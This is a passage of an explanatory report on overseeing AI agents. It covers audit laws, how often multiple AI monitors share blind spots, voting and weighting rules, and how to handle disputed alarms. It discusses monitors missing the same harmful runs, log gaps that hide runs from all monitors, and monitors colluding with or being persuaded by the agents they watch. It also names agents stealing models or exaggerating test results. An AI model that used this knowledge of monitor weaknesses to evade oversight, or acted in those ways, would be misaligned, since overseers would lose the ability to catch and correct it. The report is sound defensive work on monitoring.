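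The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that New York City's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had relied largely on complaints, but job applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know exists.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. They concluded that it did not define clearly enough which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle the definitions among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

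Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. The law uses revenue to determine which developers need an audit, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its technology differently, and a missing summary will be obvious. The law is more exposed to the other weakness because it leaves "best practices" open in a field that has few, so companies and their auditors could choose whichever practices make the audit easiest to pass.

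Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. This is a drawback of requiring reviews by law, but developers who volunteer for review can withdraw from it. A legal minimum seems worth having if reviewers remain free to do more.

### The European Union

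The EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not require them to hire an outsider for this.

It does give the European Commission a power that no American regulator has under the laws described above. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. Developers cannot choose these experts or stop the Commission from appointing them again. But the power helps only if the Commission uses it and can find experts who are not already working for the developers.

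Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter a lot because reviewers are scarce. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta declined.

The code lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard, so an evaluator could examine monitors when judging whether a model is safe enough. It is less certain that the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them, because its duties centre on models that companies place on the market. METR worries most about agents that work only inside the company that built them.

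### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is unusual because it requires more than one person to check a system's output. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

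The rule protects against false matches because both people must agree. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But the rule also misses more true matches. If each reviewer recognises 95% of them, both will confirm only about 90%. That is reasonable when the likely harm is the arrest of an innocent person. It would be a poor rule for stopping a dangerous agent, because waiting for two monitors to agree would let more harmful runs continue.

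The rule depends heavily on the word "separately", which the Act does little to define. Its preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Both may see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score from the software. They would then tend to make the same mistakes, and the 1% could rise towards 10%. EU or national law can also waive the rule where it would be disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

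### The auditor's own tools

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, governs the bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI. It requires these bodies to be impartial with respect to people, money and control. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this is no longer enough, because auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI. If the auditor's model and the audited agent come from the same model family, they may miss the same faults even though the two organisations are unrelated.

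They propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share components, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An auditor paid by the developer, as in Illinois, would get 2 for control. If that auditor used the developer's own model to read the logs, the audit would get 0 for shared components and therefore 0 overall.

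That seems too harsh on an audit that also includes good interviews and a careful count of coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander soften it by treating a person who repeats an important check as sharing no components with the AI. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, assisted by a second agent of the same family, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure illustrates the danger rather than measuring it, because their model assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's.

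An auditor could satisfy any of the tests of independence described here while relying on a monitor that the developer built. Illinois's test concerns financial interests, and Local Law 144's concerns the auditor's interests and past involvement with the tool. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover control, payment and employment. The EU code concerns the evaluator's independence from the developer, and Article 14(5) concerns two people.

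California could close part of the gap without a new statute. Applicants under SB 813 must already list the technologies and methods they propose to use, and auditors under AB 1405 must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their procedures. The agency could ask them to name the AI models they use and the companies that made them. An auditor could also give two models the same staged cases and count the faults that both miss, a number that the models' names alone would not reveal.

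## When does a second monitor catch what the first one missed?

Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 staged harmful runs in that test, and each of two monitors misses 100 of them. If the misses are unrelated, the second monitor will catch about 90 of the 100 runs that the first one missed, because it catches 90% of runs overall, and about 10 will get past both. If both monitors miss the same 100 runs, all 100 will get past and the second monitor adds nothing.

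Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. If each monitor misses a harmful run with probability *p*, then:

chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term, *p*², is the chance that both miss when their misses are unrelated. With complete overlap the chance would be *p*, which is larger by *p*(1 − *p*), and ρ is the fraction of that difference to add. For two monitors that each miss 10%:

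| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). A developer that multiplied the two miss rates would claim to catch 99% of harmful runs. At a correlation of 0.44, it would catch about 95%, so about five times as many harmful runs would escape as it claimed.

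When the monitors have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both miss a harmful run is *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). A weaker second monitor can therefore be the better choice, at least before counting false alarms, if its misses are less correlated with the first monitor's. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful runs, adding another that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.44, leaves about 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1, leaves 4.4%.

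Measuring the overlap requires a large test, because only the runs that the first monitor missed can show what the second one adds. If the first monitor missed about 20 of 200 staged runs and the second caught 10 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of missed runs that the second monitor catches would be 27% to 73%.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap for nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

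The judges were wrong on about 32% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of judges with a formula from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent opinions divides the random variation by *n*. When the opinions are correlated, the variation falls by less, and the same reduction would take only this many independent opinions:

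effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. The first five are equivalent to nearly 2.0, so the last four add very little. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, about 2.6 here, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs.

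Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs and a model that sided with a reasonable minority counted as wrong. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.7. In a separate test with fixed correct answers, where the judges chose the better of two responses, the effective number was 2.0.

Going from judging sentences to monitoring agents is a bigger step. An agent's run may last for hours and contain many separate clues, so two monitors could flag it based on different clues. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in work such as code review. The result is a good reason to measure the overlap between monitors, but it doesn't justify using the 0.39 figure in a safety case (a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough to use).

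### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers had the same hope for redundancy decades ago. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

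Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them. Many of these failures came from similar misunderstandings. For example, three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of the two. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

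Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misstating it. The two had originally tested one small application and concluded that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it doesn't work.

The same programs also provide good evidence for redundancy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that systems that needed two of their three programs to be right were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A developer that adds a second monitor can reasonably expect an improvement, but needs to test its own pair to know how large it is.

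### Hard cases are enough to produce overlap

Programmers working independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically, and their model applies just as well to monitors.

Suppose two monitors review the same 1,000 harmful runs, of which 100 are hard to detect and 900 are easy. Each monitor misses 70% of the hard runs and one in thirty of the easy ones, for a total of 70 + 30 = 100 runs, or 10%. If their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 of the hard runs and 1 of the easy ones. That is 50 runs, or 5%, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

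A run's difficulty is the probability that a monitor of a given kind misses it. The chance that two monitors of that kind both miss a run is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every run is equally hard. In practice some runs will be harder than others, so monitors developed in the same way will tend to miss the same ones.

When failures are rare, two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If their failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.003% of demands, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, which is more than a hundred times higher.

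*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different cases hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and which can be negative. Suppose half of all harmful runs involve deception in the agent's messages and the other half involve suspicious network traffic. One monitor misses 20% of the deceptive runs and none of the others, and a second does the reverse. Each misses 10% of harmful runs overall, but no run gets past both, whereas 1% would if their misses were independent.

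Real monitors are unlikely to divide the work so neatly, but the result still suggests that a developer needs a second monitor that works differently from the first. Two teams that avoid talking to each other will probably build monitors that do badly on the same runs.

### Is there a limit that more monitors cannot lower?

Monitors can also miss a run for the same reason, and adding another monitor with the same weakness cannot help. Safety engineers have long planned for such common-cause failures using the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that share a cause with failures of the other components. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975.

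If each monitor misses 10% of harmful runs and 5% of those misses are common to all monitors (a beta factor of 5%), then they all miss the same 0.5% of harmful runs, and adding more monitors can't bring the combined miss rate below that. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that in this model, changing how many components have to agree doesn't change the common-cause part. The international standard IEC 61508 puts beta factors at 0.5% to 5% for electronic logic and 1% to 10% for sensors.

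Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the model to AI reviewers. Starting from a correlation of about 0.44 and a miss rate of 10%, they calculated a beta factor of 46%, which means that similar reviewers together would still miss at least 4.6% of cases, however many were added. If that were right, adding one reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the others' would reduce misses more than adding any number of similar ones.

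The floor is an assumption of the model, though, and a correlation between pairs of monitors cannot prove that it exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit a critic, Toeda, with pointing out that variation in difficulty can produce the same correlation with no floor at all. In that model, even the hardest run has some chance of detection, so each new monitor lowers the number of misses. Their figures show how far apart the two models get:

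| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The last two columns are identical for two monitors, so a reviewer needs results from at least three monitors to tell the models apart. With nine monitors, the predictions differ by a factor of five.

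Kohli's results allow a rough check of the two models. Given the judges' average error rate and correlation, the shared-cause model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and that all nine would be right on about 116. The varying-difficulty model predicts about 47 and 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290. Varying difficulty therefore explains these judges' results far better, and the floor implied by the correlation is much too high. A small floor could still exist among the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong.

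The cases that are hard for models also seem to differ from those that are hard for people. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them and found that this disagreement explained only 7% of the main panel's shortfall in accuracy, or about 14% with finer groups. People may therefore find some of the models' hard cases easy, which is mildly encouraging for human review.

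Some floors in AI monitoring are certain, however. A gap in the logs, like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, hides the same harmful runs from every monitor that relies on those logs. Developers should look for this kind of floor first because they can find it by counting, without a statistical model.

Very low miss rates are hard to establish by any of these methods. If two monitors each miss one run in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that joint rate directly would take about three million staged runs with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates and that subjective arguments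 are too weak to replace the experiments.

### Do models from different companies fail differently?

Buying the second monitor from another company is the easiest way to make the two differ, but the evidence suggests this helps less than one would hope.

In Kohli's main test, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. If two monitors each miss 10%, choosing the second from a different company would raise the share of the first monitor's misses that it catches from about 51% to 55%. But each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the test of choosing between two responses, using different companies lowered the correlation by more, 0.11.

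*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges built on openly available models were worth 3.5 independent ones. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2, half of what Kohli found, so the correlation evidently depends on the models and the task. The researchers had predicted that errors would be more strongly correlated among judges that shared a model family or a style of instructions, but neither factor explained the shared errors. In one dataset the family effect was large enough to meet their threshold, but even there the ten judges were worth only 3.4 independent ones.

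Better models' mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. So a customer who buys models from two companies may still get the same model under different names.

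*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models answering a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is a different measure from the correlation used above, and it has no direct equivalent in monitoring, because a monitor that only flags or passes a run can miss a bad run in only one way, by passing it. The paper's more relevant result is that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

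*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model answered incorrectly. Those models are now old, and a mistake in the benchmark's answer key would look the same as a shared blind spot. A reviewer who finds staged runs that every monitor misses should likewise check that the runs are actually harmful.

Monitors can also share errors with the agent they watch. Language models tend to prefer text like their own, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier study that measured this bias in GPT-4 at 0.520, where zero would mean no preference. A monitor may find the agent's excuse for a harmful action convincing because it would have reasoned the same way, though a preference for its own prose is only indirect evidence of this. A developer could test it directly by having agents from two model families carry out the same harmful tasks,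 then comparing how often monitors from each family catch each agent.

A second company's model may still help, because a fault that one company introduced in training might affect all its models and nobody else's, and ordinary benchmarks may not reveal it. But a developer that wants two monitors to miss different runs will have to do more than use different suppliers.

### Better ways to make monitors differ

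Small differences between monitors do little to stop them from making the same mistakes. When Kohli reworded the judges' instructions or changed the order of the possible answers, the judges' effective number barely moved from 2.2. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors also persisted across models trained from different random starting points. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor differences in how people developed the 27 programs would probably not prevent many of the faults behind the shared failures.

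Giving the second monitor a different kind of input looks more promising. Littlewood and colleagues describe aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles, so that a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Similarly, a developer could have one monitor read the agent's chain of thought and a second examine network traffic recorded outside the agent's computer. The traffic may contain something that the chain of thought leaves out.

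The second monitor's input has to add information that the first monitor lacks. Suppose a developer pairs a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning with one that does not, and they catch 80% and 52% of harmful runs, the rates METR found. If their misses were unrelated, 0.20 × 0.48, or 9.6%, of harmful runs would get past both. But if the monitor that reads the reasoning also sees all the actions, it may already catch everything the other one does, and 20% would still get past both. The monitors' misses are more likely to be unrelated if the second one reads network records from a separate source than if it reads a shortened copy of the same log.

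Engineers have also tried running the same program on slightly different input. Littlewood and colleagues report that when one of the 27 programs failed, a small change to the data always cured the failure for some faults and almost never did for others. Having a monitor read a reworded version of the agent's record might likewise help it catch some kinds of misses but not others. This would be easy to try, but the developer should test it on runs that the monitor missed the first time.

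**Fixed rules** differ from AI monitors in a more basic way because they do not interpret the agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on them. For example, a rule might flag every connection to an address that is not on an approved list, but it would miss any harm that does not involve such a connection. Suppose an AI monitor misses 100 harmful runs, 40 of which involve an unapproved connection. The rule would catch those 40 and miss the other 60. When the rule is used as a second monitor, those 40 catches matter more than its overall catch rate, which might be poor.

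Rules can still miss the same problems as AI monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a fixed check that reads the same records through the same connection as an AI monitor also misses anything absent from those records. The person who writes the rule may also have configured the agent and misunderstood the same requirement both times.

**Human readers** have the highest measured independence from one another. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence-judging datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and it may favour them because the correct answers came from the same pool of people. It also doesn't show how much human errors overlap with the models' errors, which a developer adding human review to an AI monitor needs to know. People can also make the same mistakes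 as one another, as the 27 programs showed.

People lose much of this advantage if they read only a monitor's summary of a run, because they will miss any important step the summary leaves out. A developer with limited staff time would do better to have people read a few complete records before seeing the monitor's conclusions.

All these measurements assume that monitors make their mistakes separately, and they would not apply if AI monitors colluded with each other or with the agent they were watching.

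Most developers seem likely to gain more from a second source of records and a few fixed rules than from a third or fourth AI monitor reading the same log. Human readers can then search for what the automated monitors miss. A developer should test each candidate addition on harmful runs that its present monitor has missed. Out of 100 such runs, a candidate with an excellent overall catch rate might flag 40, while one with a mediocre overall rate flags 70. The second candidate is probably the better addition, provided that staff can handle its false alarms.

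## What should happen when monitors disagree?

The number of false alarms staff get depends on how the monitoring system combines its monitors' verdicts. Suppose three monitors read every run and make mistakes independently. Each catches 80% of harmful runs and falsely flags 1% of the 100,000 harmless runs that a developer's agents complete in a day. If one flag is enough to alert staff, the system catches almost every harmful run but overwhelms staff with about 3,000 false alarms a day. If all three monitors must agree, staff get almost no false alarms, but the system misses about half of the harmful runs.

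### Counting the votes

| Rule | Harmful runs caught | False alarms a day | Caught if all three share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |
| Alarm if any of the three flags | 99.2% | 2,970 | 94.6% |
| Alarm if at least two flag | 89.6% | 30 | 88.6% |
| Alarm only if all three flag | 51.2% | 0.1 | 56.7% |

The second and third columns show the results if the monitors err independently. In that case, the any-flag rule misses a harmful run only when all three monitors miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Exactly two monitors flag a harmful run 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and all three do so 51.2% of the time, so the two-of-three rule catches 89.6%. The false alarm rates come from the same calculations with 1% in place of 80%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the any-flag rule requires 31 people working eight-hour days, while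 the two-of-three rule requires one person for two and a half hours.

The last column shows what happens if all three monitors miss the same 5% of harmful runs. Each monitor still catches 80% overall, so it must catch 84.2% of the other 95%. The any-flag rule then catches 0.95 × (1 − 0.158³), or 94.6%, of all harmful runs. The share it misses rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.8% to 5.4%. The two-of-three rule catches only one percentage point less, because it was already missing many of those runs.

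False alarms can overlap too. Suppose 200 of the day's harmless runs look suspicious to all three monitors, perhaps because they are authorised security tests. Each monitor still raises 1,000 false alarms, but the two-of-three rule now produces about 219 a day instead of 30. Requiring all three to agree produces 200 a day, compared with one every ten days if the false alarms were independent. A developer that measures only the overlap in its monitors' misses could badly underestimate how many staff it needs.

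The best rule also depends on the harm. If ten of the day's runs are harmful, the any-flag rule catches about one more of them than the two-of-three rule does, but it raises 2,940 more false alarms. That is an acceptable number for stopping an agent from stealing a model, but far too many for catching one that exaggerates its test results. A developer can use different rules for the two. Requiring agreement makes most sense where a false alarm itself does the serious harm, as with the EU AI Act's two-person check on face matches.

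A majority vote can fail when only some of the monitors share a blind spot. If two of the three cannot detect a certain kind of attack, the two-of-three rule will never catch it, even though the third monitor flags it 80% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, as in this example, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. No fixed voting rule in its tests worked best for both this pattern and errors that most judges share.

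The researchers therefore recommend choosing the rule on a small set of cases with trusted answers. When they tried this on eight outside datasets, with 100 labelled examples for each, they ended up with a plain majority vote every time. A majority vote seems a sensible place to start, as long as the developer tests it on staged runs.

### Weighted scores

Counting flags treats them all alike, although some are much better evidence than others. Suppose the developer replaces the third monitor with a simple check on network addresses, which catches 40% of harmful runs but falsely flags only ten harmless runs a day. A run flagged only by one of the AI monitors is harmful about one time in 1,000, while a run flagged only by the address check is harmful about one time in 60. A majority vote would discard both flags, but a weighted score can keep the one from the address check.

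The system adds up the weights of the monitors that flagged the run and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the best weights for monitors that err independently once the truth is fixed:

weight = logit(catch rate) − logit(false alarm rate), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

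Each AI monitor gets a weight of 6.0 and the address check gets 8.8. With a threshold of 8, the address check can raise an alarm alone, but an AI monitor needs support from one of the others.

These weights count shared evidence twice when monitors make the same errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges in which the independence assumption leads to near-certainty about the wrong answer, even though the error rates used for each judge are correct. Their own method also estimates which judges tend to vote together. They tested it with six language models on three tasks:

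| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Weights plus shared voting patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Kohli is more pessimistic. In his tests, the best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an imaginary panel of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Kohli did not test the method that Balasubramanian and colleagues propose, so both results can be right. Their method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and none of these tasks involved watching an agent. Weighting judges by accuracy alone appears to help very little. Modelling the overlap between judges may help more, but a developer would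 need a lot of data.

### Estimating reliability without the answers

To set each monitor's weight, a developer needs to know its catch rate and false alarm rate. Staged runs provide estimates, but real runs aren't labeled as harmful or harmless. Medicine has the same problem when several doctors assess a patient and nobody can check who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers.

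Their method treats the truth about each case as a hidden quantity and gives each observer a table of error rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, illustrate it with anaesthetists who rated the health of patients. Applied to monitors, it works like this:

1. Guess which runs are harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each monitor's flags with the guesses to estimate its catch rate and false alarm rate.
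3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each run is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an example with 2,000 runs, half of them harmful, and the original three monitors, the first round estimates each monitor's catch rate at 86%. This is too high because the majority vote leaves out many of the runs that monitors missed. The second round assigns some probability of harm to runs with a single flag, which lowers the estimate to 84%. Further rounds bring it down to the true figure of 80%, even though the method has no labels showing which runs were harmful.

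This works only because the monitors err independently. The method counts agreement between monitors as evidence of the truth, even when they agree because they share an error. If all three monitors share the 5% blind spot, none of them flags the harmful runs in it, so those runs look harmless. The method then estimates that each monitor catches about 84% of harmful runs (the true figure is 80%) and that the three together miss 0.4% (the true figure is 5.4%).

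Medical statisticians know this bias. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that positive correlation between tests would make such a method overestimate their accuracy. With more than three tests, researchers can check for correlation by adding terms for it to the model and seeing whether the fit improves. The paper found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own laboratory test data, so the assumption of independent errors sometimes holds.

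The result is worse when two monitors are near copies of each other. Suppose the first two always give the same verdict and the third errs independently. Perfect agreement fits the method's assumptions only if the first two are always right, so the method estimates that they make no errors. It then counts the 160 harmful runs that only the third monitor caught as false alarms, and estimates that monitor's false alarm rate at 14% instead of 1%. A developer that trusted this figure would reject the only monitor that catches harmful runs the others miss. Pullin and colleagues point out that the standard version of the method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. A developer that sees such a figure should check whether two of its monitors make the same mistakes.

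The method can also fail when harms are rare, because it groups runs by whatever hidden difference best explains the votes. If a day's traffic contains ten harmful runs and 200 authorised security tests that all three monitors flag, the "harmful" group may consist mostly of security tests.

In practice the results are mixed. Kohli found that the Dawid and Skene method was right on 70.7% of sentence pairs in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. In another dataset it did slightly better than the majority, at 89.5% to 88.7%. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) compared ways of combining five AI judges' scores for news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid and Skene scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. With only 50 summaries, the two were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method, which estimates fewer numbers for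 each judge, had a correlation of 0.550 with 50 summaries.

The method is still useful for noticing that a monitor has changed, for instance after an update. But a developer should mix staged runs with known answers into the batch and check the estimates against them before using the results to set weights.

### Why factories like two out of three

Chemical and oil plants use sensors to shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* describes how these safety systems can either fail to act when needed or act when nothing is wrong. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the common arrangements as a single sensor, one out of two, two out of two, and two out of three.

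Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* reports that letting either of two sensors shut down the plant makes a failure to act less than a tenth as likely but doubles the number of needless shutdowns. Requiring both sensors to agree makes needless shutdowns rare but doubles the chance of failing to act. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is a compromise that improves on a single sensor in both respects. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* reports that this arrangement is three times as likely to fail to act as one where either of two sensors can shut down the plant, and causes three times as many needless shutdowns as one where both must agree.

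AI monitors would gain much less from this arrangement, because they miss far more than a good sensor does:

| Arrangement | Misses, if each device misses 1% | Misses, if each device misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 20% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 4% |
| Two out of two | 2% | 36% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 10.4% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces misses by a factor of more than 30 when each device misses 1%, but only about halves them when each monitor misses 20%. A developer that copies the arrangement because it has a good record in industry will get most of the reduction in false alarms but little of the safety benefit. These calculations also assume that failures are independent.

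### Deciding the disputed cases

A voting rule has to treat a disputed run as either an alarm or not. The developer can instead look again at the disputed runs, a step called adjudication. With ten harmful runs a day, the three monitors divide the traffic as follows:

| Monitors that flag | Runs a day | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | nearly all |
| Two | 34 | 1 in 9 |
| One | 2,941 | 1 in 3,000 |
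| None | 97,030 | 1 in 1.2 million |

**Human review** is practical for the 34 runs with two flags, which take less than three hours to check in total, but not for the 2,941 runs with one. The reviewer should read each run's record before seeing which monitors flagged it.

Disagreement is a useful but crude guide to which verdicts people should check. Kohli's panel was wrong on 9% of the sentence pairs when its judges were unanimous and on 37% when at least one dissented. The judges disputed 68% of all pairs, and these accounted for about 250 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts. A person reviewing only the disputed pairs would therefore have had to read most of the dataset, and would still have missed the other 29 or so errors.

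**Calling a different kind of monitor** makes sense for runs with one flag. Suppose a monitor that reads network records from outside the agent's computer flags 70% of the harmful runs among them and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 30 more runs a day, the catch rate would rise from 89.6% to 96.3%, and false alarms would rise from 30 to 59. This would give most of the benefit of the any-flag rule with a fiftieth of its false alarms.

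The 70% is the weak point in this calculation because it assumes that the new monitor does not share the others' blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests small open models as an unexpected source of variety. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, but those of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so they would be more useful for raising doubts than for resolving them.

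A little direct evidence suggests that escalating selected cases to people works for agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which this raised the catch rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It warns that the result comes from one comparison at one threshold and may not hold at another.

**Holding the action** until someone decides is the safest choice and the most disruptive. If every run with one flag waited half an hour, the agents would lose about 1,470 hours a day. If only the runs with two flags waited, they would lose 17 hours. A reasonable compromise is to hold a run with one flag only when the agent's next action would be hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending files outside the company or changing who has access to a system.

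A hold also needs a deadline and a named person to make the decision. If the deadline passes without a decision, the run should stay paused, in keeping with OpenAI's rule that staff should pause activity when they cannot show that an alarm is false. Pausing also has risks. Engineers design a chemical plant to shut down into a safe state, but an agent paused halfway through changing a database may leave the data inconsistent. The developer therefore has to decide in advance where an agent can stop safely.

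### Evidence from breast screening

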